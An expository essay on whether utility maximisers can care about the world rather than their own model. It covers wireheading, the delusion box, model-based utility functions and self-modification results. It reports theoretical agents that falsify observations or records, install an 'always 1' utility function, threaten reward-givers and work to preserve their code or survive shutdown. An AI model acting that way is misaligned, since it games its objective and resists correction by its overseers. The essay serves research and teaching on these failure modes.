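# Can a utility maximiser be built to care about the world rather than about its own model of it?

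## The problem: an agent that can see its goal only through its own model

A utility maximiser is an agent that picks the action with the highest expected value of a fixed numerical function, its utility function. Decision theorists use this idea as a standard of rational choice, and AI researchers use it as an idealised picture of a very capable machine. The function can score anything, from money to paperclips, but the agent has to calculate the scores from its world model rather than from the world directly. This model is a probabilistic description of how the world works and what state it is in, which the agent has learned from its own actions and observations.

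The problem arises when the agent can change its model as well as the world, because changing the model is often much easier. An agent meant to fill a warehouse with paperclips could instead make itself believe that the warehouse is full, and it might rate this outcome just as highly. Safety researchers use the word "wireheading" for the general fault of raising a measured score by interfering with the measurement instead of achieving what it was meant to measure. Researchers have proved theorems about whether a designer can rule this out, but the problem itself can be stated with little formalism.

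### The parts of a maximiser

Suppose a program runs a paperclip factory. At each step it takes an action, such as starting a machine or turning a camera, and then receives an observation, such as a camera image. Its history is the sequence of all its actions and observations so far. From this history it forms a world model, which must assign a probability to each state the factory might be in now and predict what each available action would lead to. Its utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome.

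Write h for the history, a for an action, w for a way the world might turn out, P for the model's probabilities and U for the utility function. The agent then chooses

a* = argmax_a Σ_w P(w | h, a) · U(w)

For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of every outcome its model allows by the probability the model gives that outcome after this history and this action, then adds up the products. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest one. If starting a machine gives a 90% chance of 100 new paperclips and a 10% chance of a jam and none, and each paperclip counts for one, the expected utility is 90. Saying that such an agent "wants" paperclips is shorthand for saying that U goes up with the number of paperclips.

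The formula does not specify what w is, and most of the dispute is about this choice. A whole course of events looks like a better candidate than a snapshot of the world at some moment, because with a snapshot nobody could value bringing up a child over having a grown one appear. But w could also be something much nearer the agent, such as the images from its cameras or the contents of its own records.

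Real systems need not work this way, but there is an argument that advanced ones will. It holds that an agent that breaks the expected-utility rule is open to exploitation, because someone could lead it through a series of trades, each of which it accepts, that leave it worse off for certain. Being exploitable interferes with acting competently, so sophisticated systems are unlikely to be exploitable and are therefore likely to be maximisers. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, argues that this argument fails, and that this is a reason to work with several models of advanced AI at once. The maximiser is best treated as one such model, useful because it has few enough parts to examine one at a time.

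The problem also assumes that the agent has a world model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that loops of perception and action can produce intelligent behaviour without an internal description of the world. *General agents need world models*, a 2025 machine-learning paper, argues against this view. If it is right, designers who want a widely capable agent cannot avoid the problem by leaving out the model.

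### Paperclips drawn on a map

An undated comic play, written for an online forum, presents the argument through talking paperclips. The paperclips are in a room with two machines. One machine looks out of the window and draws a paperclip on a large map for each one it sees. The other scans the map and sets a brass counter to the number of distinct paperclips on it. The counter represents the utility function, and everyone in the room wants it to go up.

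A message arrives by pneumatic tube saying that colleagues have made 100 paperclips too far away for anyone in the room ever to see. A middle-ranking paperclip wants to draw them on the map, and argues reasonably that if only the window machine may draw, the group will in effect stop caring about any paperclip it is unlikely to see. A senior paperclip forbids it. He says only the fixed machinery may touch the map, because they will go mad once they start updating it according to what they wish. The middle-ranking paperclip draws the 100 anyway, notices how easy it was, and keeps drawing more. The counter rises, but the number of paperclips outside doesn't change.

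The obvious fix is a better drawing machine, which the room has in the next scene. It reads messages in English, updates the map to match, and can somehow spot every lie. When a note arrives in French, which the machine can't read, somebody in the room has to translate it, and the junior sees another chance to mislead the machine. Strictly, a machine that catches every lie ought to catch a false translation too, so the scene proves less than it is meant to. But it does show that a fixed procedure for updating a map covers only the kinds of evidence its builders foresaw, and that somebody has to deal with the rest.

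A paperclip maximiser is hard to design because it should count real paperclips it will never see, but not paperclips that exist only in its model. If the agent can't change its model, it can't add invented paperclips, but it also misses real ones outside its view. Letting it change the model allows it to include those real paperclips, along with invented ones.

### A separate department for accuracy

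In the play's last scene, a new group called the Accurites takes charge of the map, so the maximiser no longer keeps it. The Accurites have their own counter, which goes up when the map correctly predicts what is outside. They don't care about paperclips, and they can't send messages out of the room. Nobody draws imaginary paperclips any more, but the two groups now disagree about nearly everything else.

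The Accurites want more space and more pens so that they can record the position of every leaf on a tree. The paperclips want the space for themselves, and they want the pens used to track a human fleet that is tearing through Alpha Centauri. Humans are harder to predict than leaves, so tracking the fleet would do less for the Accurites' accuracy. The paperclips have destroyed the relay that carried news from Sirius, because it had started to bring reports of destroyed paperclips, and each report would have lowered the total on the brass counter. Meanwhile, the Accurites have worked out the true mathematical essence of paperclips and upgraded the counter to match. In their simulations, it counts 10% fewer paperclips for eternity. The paperclips start throwing furniture, and neither side notices a human eye at the window.

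The author concludes from this that if a maximiser's utility comes from its model, designers cannot let it choose how that model changes. They also cannot simply hand control of the model to a separate system, because that system and the maximiser will compete over resources and over what to do in the world. A workable design needs some way to settle these conflicts, which would make it more than an ordinary maximiser.

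The relay is the most troubling detail in the story because the paperclips never edited the map. They took an ordinary action in the world, and the map stayed wrong in their favour. Guarding the model against direct edits therefore achieves less than it seems to, because an agent's actions also affect what it later observes. The extreme case is the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations.

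Accuracy is also an awkward goal in itself. *A Puzzle About Desire* makes four plausible assumptions about an ideally rational agent. She knows what she believes. She wants to believe only truths. If she wants Q to be true if P is, and knows that P is true, then she wants Q to be true. She never wants both a thing and its opposite. Now suppose she believes that a hostile fleet is coming. She knows she believes this, and because she wants to believe only truths, she wants the fleet to be coming if she believes it is. She therefore wants the fleet to come, and so does not want it to stay away. The same reasoning applies to any belief, so she can never want the world to be different from how she thinks it is. The paper calls this the Wishful Thinking Puzzle.

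A machine component scored on how well its model matches the world can raise its score by improving the model or by making the world easier to model, and the scoring does not favour the first. The Accurites cannot do the second because they cannot send messages out.

### The reply

One commenter called the play a strawman, arguing that an agent wants the world to have certain properties and values an accurate map as a means to that. Such an agent doesn't need the Accurites. It has a model of its own map-making, and it decides whether to spend an hour charting the fleet, charting leaves or making paperclips by estimating which adds most to expected utility.

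The play's author replied that the agent knows the world's properties only through its map. "Achieving the goal" could then mean only that the map shows the goal achieved, since the agent could be a brain in a vat with no better source to consult. The commenter responded that the agent decides using the map it has now. That map can include predictions about the maps the agent would have later, and judged by the current map, a later one covered in drawn paperclips is false.

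Suppose that the factory program can either start its machine, which would make an expected 90 paperclips, or write 1,000 fictitious paperclips into its own records, and that its present model correctly predicts the results of both.

| What w stands for | Start the machine | Falsify the records |
|---|---|---|
| New paperclips in the records afterwards | 90 | 1,000 |
| New paperclips in the warehouse, as the present model predicts them | 90 | 0 |

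The program has the same knowledge, follows the same rule and has only its map in both rows. Having only a map therefore cannot be what drives an agent to deceive itself, and the commenter is right to that extent.

Whether anyone can build the agent in the lower row is a separate question. Another participant said there was neither a proof nor a working demonstration. The author asked for a toy program on which to test intuitions. The commenter thought intuitions were irrelevant, because an agent programmed to maximise expected utility, rather than the expected perception of utility, will do that. This is correct about the formula, but it doesn't explain how a program can refer to the actual warehouse rather than to a variable in its memory that a programmer has labelled "warehouse". A program that searches for the best aeroplane wing inside a fluid simulator is also a maximiser, but nothing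 in it refers to real aeroplanes, and the engineers who use it supply that connection.

Some goals avoid this form of the problem. A third participant imagined eating something they expected to enjoy, feeling disgust, and correcting their model. The author conceded that a pleasure maximiser should avoid the problems in the play, since it can detect pleasure immediately, without a map, whereas an agent has to infer the presence of paperclips from a lot of processed evidence. But an agent whose goal is a feeling or a signal has no reason to care where that feeling or signal comes from.

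### What "realist" means

The author was unsure whether a maximiser of this kind would be a realist or would fall into solipsism once it could alter its model. A realist maximiser here is one that acts to make its goal true in the world, not to make itself believe or observe that it is true. People draw the same distinction about themselves. Someone may care whether their friends actually like and respect them, not merely whether it feels that way, and must then accept never being quite sure how well things are going.

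The play suggests a test in which we offer the agent 100 real paperclips that it will never hear about again, in exchange for something small, and 1,000 drawings of paperclips for nothing. A realist makes the trade for the real paperclips and ignores the drawings.

Moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks of them, is a different subject. A realist maximiser need not care about such facts, and its goal may be as pointless as making paperclips.

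Accurate beliefs are also neither necessary nor sufficient for realism in this sense. A realist can be badly wrong about how many paperclips there are, and waste a year feeding wire into a broken machine, while still aiming at paperclips. The junior paperclip knows that the paperclips he is drawing do not exist, but he is not a realist.

*Decision Theory FAQ* distinguishes right decisions from rational ones with an example from the philosopher Martin Peterson. In 1700 King Carl of Sweden, with 8,000 troops, attacked a Russian army about ten times as large, and won because an unexpected blizzard blinded the Russians. His decision was right, because no alternative would have turned out better, but it was irrational, because he had no good reason to expect to win. Whether Carl was a realist is a separate question, which depends on whether he wanted the Russian army beaten or only wanted news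 that it had been.

### What the sceptic still wanted to know

Saying that an agent cares about the world doesn't specify how to design one, so the play's author asked what the domain of its utility function is, meaning what kind of object the function takes as input. The commenter proposed possible states of the block universe, which is the whole world, past and future included. That rules out scoring camera images. But the agent can only consider such universes as its model describes them, and the proposal as yet leaves open what connects those descriptions to the actual universe.

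The commenter said that the utility function may change only when discoveries about how the universe works reveal that it rests on a fundamental misconception. The Accurites' new theory of paperclips looks like such a discovery. An agent's ontology is the set of basic kinds of thing and state in which its model describes the world. The author did not deny that a maximiser could translate its goal from an old ontology into a new one, but asked why it would. If the new theory means 10% fewer paperclips for ever, an agent that scores itself by its paperclip count has an obvious reason to prefer the old one.

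A model of the whole universe includes the agent, which contains the model, which includes the agent again, and so on without end. The agent is also embedded, meaning that it is a physical part of the world it models and acts on, so it can affect the memory that stores its model.

The author's last puzzle was how such an agent could know what it will do before it decides. A map that covers the future includes the agent's next action. If the action is already on the map, there seems to be nothing left to decide. If the agent leaves that part blank, it lacks a description of the universe to score. The expected-utility rule makes this harder because it requires a prediction about every available action, including those the agent will reject. The author wondered whether formal proofs were supposed to resolve this, and wanted to see a more or less formal specification before judging which pitfalls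 the agent would avoid.

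## What the utility function reads: rewards, observations or a learned model

Most formal specifications of a maximiser start from AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI treats every program that could have produced its observations so far as a possible environment. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2^−n, so simpler explanations count for more. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected reward across all these programs. No computer could carry out the full calculation, but the definition is exact enough to reason about.

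Each observation that AIXI receives includes a number, the reward, and AIXI's utility is the sum of these rewards. Later proposals keep most of AIXI's design but calculate utility from either the history of actions and observations or the states of a model that the agent has learned.

### Rewards and the delusion box

Rewards let designers direct an agent without describing the goal to it. In the paperclip factory, a counter at the warehouse door could send the program a point for every carton that passes. The program's utility then depends on the points, and on the cartons only while they are the easiest source of points. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, the forum writer Anja compares AIXI's calculation to maximising the height of some bars on a screen. The agent cannot connect the bars to any pattern in its environment, and it will use any available means to raise them. If a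 person awards the points by pressing a button, the agent may do as well by threatening that person as by pleasing them.

One reader of this argument objected that being able to cheat does not make cheating likely. The chess computer Deep Blue could only make chess moves, so no amount of computing power would have let it blackmail its programmers. The objection is fair, so the argument needs a premise about what the agent can act on.

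Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) supplies that premise by introducing the delusion box. The paper divides the agent's surroundings into an inner environment, which stands for the ordinary world, and a box that every observation passes through on its way to the agent. Each action has one part that acts on the inner environment and another that is a program for the box to run on the incoming observation. At first the box lets everything through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to output anything.

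Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects from honest work if the box exists. If the agent tries to use the box, it gets a reward of 1 at every step if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't. Trying to use the box therefore has an expected reward of at least P per step.

If the agent abstains, it gets r on average in the case where the box exists. In the other case it can't get more than 1. Abstaining is therefore worth at most rP + (1 − P). Using the box is certainly better once

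P > rP + 1 − P, which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r)

For an honest reward of 0.8 this comes to 1/1.2, or 5/6, so the agent uses the box by the time it is about 83% sure there is one. For an honest reward of 0.5 the figure is 2/3, and for 0.99 it is about 99%. A higher honest reward raises the threshold, but only a perfect honest reward at every step removes the incentive to use the box.

These figures are upper limits because the bounds assume the least favourable case for trying to use the box. If there is no box, an agent that tries to use one earns nothing, while an agent that doesn't try earns the maximum. If the agent lost nothing by trying, it would try at any probability above zero that the box exists.

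Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" because they do not claim the rigour of theorems, and Hibbard (2012) also notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that they are not complete proofs. The largest gap is in how P gets above the threshold. The agent doesn't know at the start that part of its action programs a box, and Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough for P to be as high as the argument needs. An agent that settled into a routine early might never discover this. A designer also can't use the inequality to tell whether a particular machine can reach anything like a delusion box, which was the point about Deep Blue.

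A reward maximiser that uses the box could still be dangerous. It only has to overwrite the reward, so it can let the rest of each observation through and keep track of the world. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can read and rewrite the agent's own code. In one special case, the agent can run only its original program or a "simpleton" program that always outputs zeros, and information about the world still gets past the box. The agent can then get the maximum reward for as long as its original program survives, and they argue that the best possible reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its code.

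### Goals written in terms of observations

"Wireheading" is named after a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of their brains. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the delusion box a precise analogy to this for an agent with a reward signal. Other agents have no reward to stimulate, so their behaviour cannot match the rats' as closely, but they do have observations, which the box can alter.

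Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has no reward. Its designers write a test that the sequence of observations either passes or fails. The agent can pass it only once, and every step of delay halves the value of passing. Suppose three particular observations in a row would pass the test, and getting them without the box takes ten steps. Using the box is then worth at least P × 2^−3 and not using it is worth at most 2^−10, so the agent uses the box once P is above 2^−7, or 1 in 128. This threshold is much lower than the reward maximiser's 5/6 because the value of passing falls so quickly with delay. The goal-seeking agent also has to replace its observations, so unlike the reward maximiser, it can no longer see the world.

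An agent that scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation has the same problem. It can make the box output zeros forever and never make another mistake. The Accurites in the paperclip play could do much the same by painting over the window.

Of the four agents, the knowledge-seeking agent is the exception. Its utility is higher when its starting beliefs gave its history a lower probability, because an improbable history rules out many candidate environments. Observations it writes for itself don't help, because every environment with a delusion box would have shown it the same thing, so none of these environments is ruled out. To narrow the list further, the agent has to look at the inner environment.

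Ring and Orseau make this argument only for a version of the agent that already knows its true environment when it predicts the results of its actions, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They also conclude only that the agent "will not consistently use the delusion box", so it might still use the box occasionally. The exception is of limited help for most purposes, because a designer who wants paperclips has little use for an agent that seeks surprise.

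The goal-seeking agent's test depends only on observations. In the same year, Daniel Dewey proposed observation-utility maximisers, whose utility function depends on the whole history, including the agent's own actions. Such an agent maximises expected utility in the ordinary way, with complete histories as the outcomes. Any reward signal is just another observation, and it matters only as much as the utility function makes it matter. Anja gave AIXI the same kind of utility function.

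Reading the actions does help. Suppose the factory program tapes a photograph of a full warehouse over its camera lens. A function that reads only images has to give the photograph the same score as a warehouse that is really full. A function that also reads actions can give the photograph no credit, but only if its designers anticipated the trick. Alex Mennen's 2012 forum post *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions* argues that designers could penalise every action that looks like wireheading, but their list of such actions would have to be perfect, because the agent would exploit any flaw in it.

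The observation-utility form is also too general to guarantee anything about behaviour. Dewey showed that any agent can be described as an observation-utility maximiser by assigning a utility of 1 to histories in which every action is the one that agent would have taken, and 0 to all others. The description therefore fits agents that wirehead as well as agents that care about the world. Dewey also proposed agents that hold a pool of possible utility functions and weight each one by its probability given the history. Designers then don't have to write down the right function in advance, but they do have to specify what counts as evidence for it.

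### Hibbard's two steps

Hibbard proposes that the utility function should read the agent's model of the world. He takes the idea from his own motives. His dogs are out of sight as he writes, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and because he can't hear them he believes they are resting. He judges them to be reasonably happy without observing them. Watching a film that evening would change what he sees and hears but not what he believes about the dogs.

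The agent first infers a model from its history h:

q* = argmax_q P(h | q) · 2^−|q|

Here q is a candidate program that may include random steps, and |q| is its length in bits. P(h | q) is the probability that q would have produced the agent's observations, given the agent's actions. For example, if a program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 at each step, the probability that it outputs 1, 0, 1 is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. AIXI keeps every program that fits its history, whereas Hibbard's agent keeps only the one with the highest product.

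The second step computes utility from that model:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q*) · u_q*(h, z)

Each z is a possible sequence of the model's internal states, including states the agent can't observe. If the factory's model gives a 70% chance that the warehouse holds 100 paperclips and a 30% chance that it is empty, the history has a utility of 70, whatever the camera shows.

Hibbard tests the idea on two small worlds. The second contains a single bit, s, which the agent's sensor normally displays. A hidden clock sets s to a random value every four steps. At each step the agent names a value and gets a utility of 1 if s has that value at the next step. The agent can also switch on an override, which makes the sensor display whatever the agent chooses without changing s.

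An agent that watches the sensor sees each new value when it arrives and knows that it will last for another three steps. It is therefore certain to be right three times out of four and has to guess the fourth time, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. An agent that keeps the override on can't see s at all, so it has to guess every time and averages 0.5.

If the agent instead gets its point when its guess matches the sensor rather than s, it can use the override to make the sensor match every guess. Hibbard works out only the lower row of this table, but the upper row follows from the same rules.

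| What the guess has to match | Watching | Keeping the override on |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor's display | 0.875 | 1 |
| The bit s in the learned model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Ring and Orseau's inequality gives a threshold of 8/9 for an honest reward of 0.875. An agent that has learned how this world works is practically certain that the override exists, so it would be well past that threshold. The lower row comes out differently because the model includes the override. The agent has learned that when the override is on, the display follows the agent's own choice and carries no information about s. The main advantage over a utility function that reads the raw history is that Hibbard's designers don't have to anticipate the tape over the lens, because the agent learns what tape does to a camera.

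Hibbard compares an agent that always watches the world with one that always deludes itself, and leaves out the cases in between. An agent that knows the clock needs to look only once every four steps, just after the bit has changed. It could leave the override on for the other three steps and still average 0.875, the same as if it watched all the time.

In Hibbard's other example, the goal concerns something the agent can never see. The world has three bits. The agent's sensors show two of them, and the agent gets a utility of 1 for naming the third. The bits normally run through a fixed cycle of seven configurations, but at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them comes out wrong. The agent can also turn on an override that replaces both sensor readings. Hibbard proves that once the agent has learned the correct model, it leaves the override off, because without its sensors it would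 gradually lose its place in the cycle. After 69 unobserved steps, the chance that nothing has gone wrong is about half.

It is less certain that the agent will learn the correct model. Hibbard had a computer check 1,458 simple sets of rules for the three bits. Only two reproduced the seven-step cycle, and they were equivalent ways of writing the true rules. Coincidences could still mislead the agent, for example if the errors happened to fall on the steps where it took a particular action. Hibbard argues that this is very unlikely after a long enough training period, but he does not claim to have proved it.

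### What the two examples leave open

Hibbard says he has demonstrated his approach by examples and has not proved that some broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. His general argument is that an agent built this way maximises utility by sharpening its estimates of the world's hidden state, which requires it to keep observing. In both examples, though, the goal is to guess the value of a bit, so better information directly raises the score. A paperclip maximiser doesn't score higher for knowing how many paperclips there are, so it has reason to observe only when that would help it make more.

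He admits a related limit. In a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything without further observation, so its utility function gives it no reason to keep observing. This may not matter while the model is right, but an agent that has stopped observing will not find out if the model is wrong.

The agent needs a goal from the start, before it has learned a model for the goal to refer to. Hibbard proposes writing the goal as a specification, which might include text, images or sounds, and having the agent search its learned model for something that matches. In the three-bit world the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", and the learned model has exactly one such variable. For a real agent, Hibbard imagines something like a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy, which requires the agent to find both John Smith and his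 health in its model. If nothing matches, the agent either fails or keeps learning in case a match appears later. Hibbard assumes that matching algorithms are available and does not discuss them.

Whether designers can define a model-based utility function therefore depends on how much they know about the environment in advance. They can program a complete model of chess and define the goal directly on it. They know enough about the physical world to write specifications, and Hibbard thinks this will usually be sufficient. If they know nothing about the environment, they can't define a model-based utility function. Hibbard adds that defining a goal in terms of observations would be no easier, since nobody could say which observations are good.

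No known algorithm finds the most probable program in general, so a real agent would have to use a good approximation. Hibbard also notes that the variable in his utility function is the one in the agent's model, not the one in the actual environment. If the model is wrong, the agent pursues the wrong thing. His 2013 note gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol on a table for a hair dryer and may shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. He is right that an agent with an inaccurate model will run into failures much simpler than wireheading, but this is a weak defence of the design.

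He also proves, under certain assumptions, that an agent free to rewrite its own utility function would leave it alone.

### A score for every possible world

Hibbard's agent commits itself to a single best model. Mennen's proposal keeps all of them. He starts from the observation that everything that happens in AIXI's world follows from two things, namely the program that the world runs on and the actions that the agent takes. The utility function can therefore read those two things directly. When the agent considers a plan, it takes every program q that is consistent with its history and computes

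Σ_q 2^−|q| · U(q, actions)

U computes everything that happens in program q when the agent takes those actions, including what the agent never observes, and then scores it. Mennen acknowledges that Hay had already presented a similar formula in *Optimal agents* (2005), a thesis on decision theory and AIXI.

Under this rule an agent can value paperclips it will never see, because they are part of the program's state even if they never affect its output. It would readily accept the paperclip play's offer of 100 real paperclips too far away to observe. Mennen concluded that with this formula "there is no danger of the agent wireheading".

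Anja disagreed. She argued that the designers still have to specify which combinations of action and environment involve a delusion box, which she called the same problem in different words. She imagined designers who give high scores to the actions by which a hero saves a damsel in distress, but end up with an agent that saves a princess by playing Super Mario. She proved that an agent with a well-specified utility function does not build a delusion box, but her proof assumes that the designers have already identified every environment in which an action amounts to building one and scored those cases accordingly.

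Mennen answered that this should be fairly straightforward for AIXI, which considers programs that produce identical output but do different things in the background. He seems to be right that nobody needs a list of delusion boxes. If U depends on whether the program contains a rescued princess, a box that only displays one doesn't raise the score. But U then has to identify a princess in the code of every possible program, however that program represents people and castles. Anja is therefore right that the difficulty remains, though it now lies in recognising the goal rather than the deception.

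Another commenter pointed out that AIXI's list contains only computable programs, although AIXI itself is not computable. If the agent is part of the world, the world is at least as complex as the agent, so no program on the list is an exact copy of the world. U therefore scores only approximations that were kept because they predict observations well, and these can still be badly wrong about the princess.

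Mennen's form is also closer to Dewey's than one might expect. Any utility function that reads programs can be converted into one that reads histories by taking the weighted average of its scores over all the programs consistent with each history. An agent that uses the average chooses the same actions. Hibbard's u(h) is likewise a function of the history once the agent has carried out both steps. The averaged function is harder to compute than the original, which is partly why Anja preferred the program-reading form. But because the two forms are equivalent, agents that "read histories" and agents that "read the world" are not separate classes. The important difference is whether the utility function includes an inference from the history to the world.

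### General utility functions and ignorance

Agents that never stop acting raise another problem, which Mennen illustrates with a choice between two actions, a and b. An agent that picks a forever gets a utility of 0. If it first picks b at step n, it gets 1 − 1/n. Waiting one more step is always better, so an agent that follows the formula waits forever and gets 0, although it could have come as close to 1 as it liked. Mennen excludes such cases by requiring that when a series of plans approaches a limiting plan, their utilities approach that plan's utility. He proves that a best policy then exists and that his agent follows it. As an alternative to this condition, he suggests that the agent choose at the start a policy that comes within some tiny amount of the best achievable value, and stick to it.

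Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes up the same problem for AIXI with a general utility function. They require the utility function to be continuous, which means that two histories that agree for long enough must have almost the same utility. This condition guarantees that an optimal policy exists, which may not be true otherwise. Their counterexample is nearly the same as Mennen's, with a reward of 1 − 1/t for acting at step t.

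The "ignorance" in the paper's title refers to the fact that the probabilities AIXI gives to its next observation can add up to less than 1. This happens because some of the programs on its list produce a few observations and then stop, and no algorithm can find and remove all of them. An ordinary reward maximiser conventionally handles this by counting the rewards received so far and adding nothing for the missing future. An agent that assigns utilities to entire histories needs some other rule for the missing probability.

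One established reading treats the missing probability as a chance of death, so the designers have to assign a utility to every history that breaks off. Wyeth and Hutter propose that one can just as naturally treat it as ignorance, meaning the agent has no prediction for that share. Its beliefs then correspond to a set of probability distributions, one for each way of sharing out the missing part. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate an action with the Choquet integral, which in this setting equals the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives.

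Suppose that an agent gives probability 0.4 to a future worth 1 and 0.4 to a future worth 0.5, and has no prediction for the remaining 0.2. If we read the missing 0.2 as ignorance, we assign it to the worst possible future. If that future is worth 0.5, the expected utility is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. If we read the missing 0.2 as the probability of death, the expected utility is 0.6 if the designers give dying at that point a utility of 0, and 0.8 if they give it a utility of 1.

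The choice of interpretation can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives 2 but carries a 50% chance at each step that everything ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^−t. Always playing safe is worth 1 in total, and always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if the missing probability means death. They point out that the Choquet integral gives the risky policy a higher value, because this world has no reward of 0. The integral fills in every missing step with the lowest possible reward, which is 1, and this raises the risky policy's value to 4/3. A rule that assumes the worst therefore leads this agent to take the risk, because the worst future it considers is a reward of 1 at every step rather than death.

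Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that their reading is correct. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, but they also say that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. They do prove that their reading has a computational advantage. If programs can approximate the utility function and the environment's probabilities from below, with estimates that only ever rise, then a program can approximate the agent's best achievable value in the same way. On the death reading this can fail, for example when some rewards are negative. They add that the result does not directly improve on known results on approximating AIXI.

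This goes beyond reward signals, but the utility function still takes a history of actions and observations as its input. The agent's uncertainty is only about which observations will come next, not about what lies behind those it already has. A designer could use a function like Hibbard's, which infers the warehouse's contents before scoring anything, as long as the function is continuous. The theorem would apply equally to a function that adds up pictures of paperclips, with later pictures counting for less. The optimal policy for that function would include taping a photograph over the lens if this produced more pictures.

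## Which model and which goal judge a possible future

A utility function can still reward self-deception even if it infers the warehouse's contents before it scores anything. An agent that plans ahead evaluates futures in which its world model and utility function may both have changed. Its designers therefore have to decide whether it judges those futures with its present model and utility function or with the future ones.

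### Predict everything, score only the world

Before choosing an action, a realist maximiser uses its present model to predict the world after the action, as well as the model and goal it would have by then. It scores only the predicted world, using its present utility function. It still needs to predict its later model and goal because they determine what it would do next.

Suppose the factory program again has to choose between making paperclips and falsifying its records, but with smaller numbers. "Build" makes 10 paperclips with probability 0.9 and otherwise none, while "edit" records 100 nonexistent paperclips in its map. If the program scores each future by the map it would have then, "build" is worth 9 and "edit" is worth 100. If it scores each future by how many paperclips its present model predicts will be in the warehouse, "build" is still worth 9, but "edit" is worth 0.

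The later map matters once there is a second step. Suppose the program can build in both steps, can edit the map during the first step without slowing the machine, and stops building once its map shows 100 paperclips. If it predicts that it will stop then, it values building twice at 18 and building with an edit at 9. If it assumes that it will carry on as planned whatever happens to its map, it values both plans at 18 and has no reason to leave the map alone.

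Scoring by the present model does not penalise false beliefs in themselves. If a supplier sent 20 real paperclips to any factory whose records showed 100, the edit would score higher, by 20 to 9. The agent would still be a realist, since it would be deceiving itself to get real paperclips. Designers who also want the model to stay accurate need a further rule about how beliefs change.

### The stamp collector

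The paperclip play's author objected that an agent with only a map must really be maximising something on the map. *The Stamp Collector* (Soares, 2015) answers the same objection with a parable. Some philosophers find a robot that always picks whichever option leads to the most stamps in its inventory. They discover that the robot runs a program that gets information about the world only through a few sensors. They conclude that it can't be collecting stamps and must be maximising a stamp counter in its own memory.

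Someone finds a way to raise the counter directly and offers the robot a choice between one stamp and ten extra points on the counter. The robot takes the stamp, even when the alternative is a number of points too large to write out. The philosophers try to save their theory by supposing that the robot gets a second internal quantity, "stampyness", from refusing the points. When that fails, they suppose a third quantity, which the robot gets at the instant of choosing, before anyone can interfere.

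Soares finds two mistakes in the philosophers' argument. The first is to assume that the program has more direct access to its counter than to its inventory, when both are physical things that its actions can affect. The second is to explain the robot's choice of stamps by its choice of counter values, which leaves choosing itself unexplained. Soares says instead that the program picks the action after which its model predicts the most stamps in the inventory. Somebody could build a robot that maximises its counter instead, and it would take the points.

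The objection is mistaken because a computation can run on one thing and select for another. A satellite navigation system runs on a stored map and selects for short drives. Suppose it could also halve every distance in its memory. If it used its present map to predict how long the driver would spend on the road after each option, halving the distances would not shorten the predicted drive, even though the system calculates only with stored distances.

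As the philosophers say, the robot calculates a number for each action and picks the action with the highest, but it does this before it acts, so no action can raise the number. The robot's behaviour is an assumption of the parable, so the parable can't show whether a particular program is a stamp collector.

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, use different formulas to represent different choices of which utility function is used to judge a possible future. In their model, each action has one part that affects the world and another that selects the agent's utility function for the next step, so the agent can install any utility function at any time. This exaggerates what real agents can do, but an agent that keeps its utility function when it can always change it will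 also keep it when it has fewer opportunities.

Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The most an agent can get in total is 1/(1 − γ). A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. The value Q of taking action a after history h can then take three forms:

- Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u′(h′) + γ · V(h′, π) ]
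- Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[ u(h′) + γ · V(h′, π) ]
- Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u(h′) + γ · V(h′, π′) ]

E is the average over what the agent might observe next, and h′ is the history including that observation. The agent's present utility function and policy are u and π, and the ones it will have after the action are u′ and π′. V is the value of the remaining future, which the agent calculates by the same formula. An ignorant or realistic agent keeps using u throughout this calculation, while a hedonistic agent scores each step with whichever utility function it would have installed by then.

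In the paper's example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. Because of a bug, the agent can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, good play earns an average of 0.5 per step and careless play earns 0.1. As in the formal model, the agent can make a good move and change its utility function in the same step.

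| Value function | Keep the present goal | Install "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent expects a utility of 1 at every step after the change, which adds up to 10. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well whether or not it makes the change. The realistic agent foresees that the change would make it stop caring which moves it made. It counts 0.5 for the present move plus 0.9 × 1 for the careless play that follows, which is worth 0.1 per step and adds up to 1.

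Theorem 14 generalises the top row. Installing "always 1" at every step is optimal for a hedonistic agent because no policy can beat a total of 1/(1 − γ). Everitt and colleagues add that the same holds for a hedonistic agent that foresees how its later behaviour will change, so foresight is no protection if the agent scores futures by its future goal. In the worst case, such an agent cares only about surviving to receive its new scores, and could be hard to stop. Alternatively, it might not care whether anyone shuts it down.

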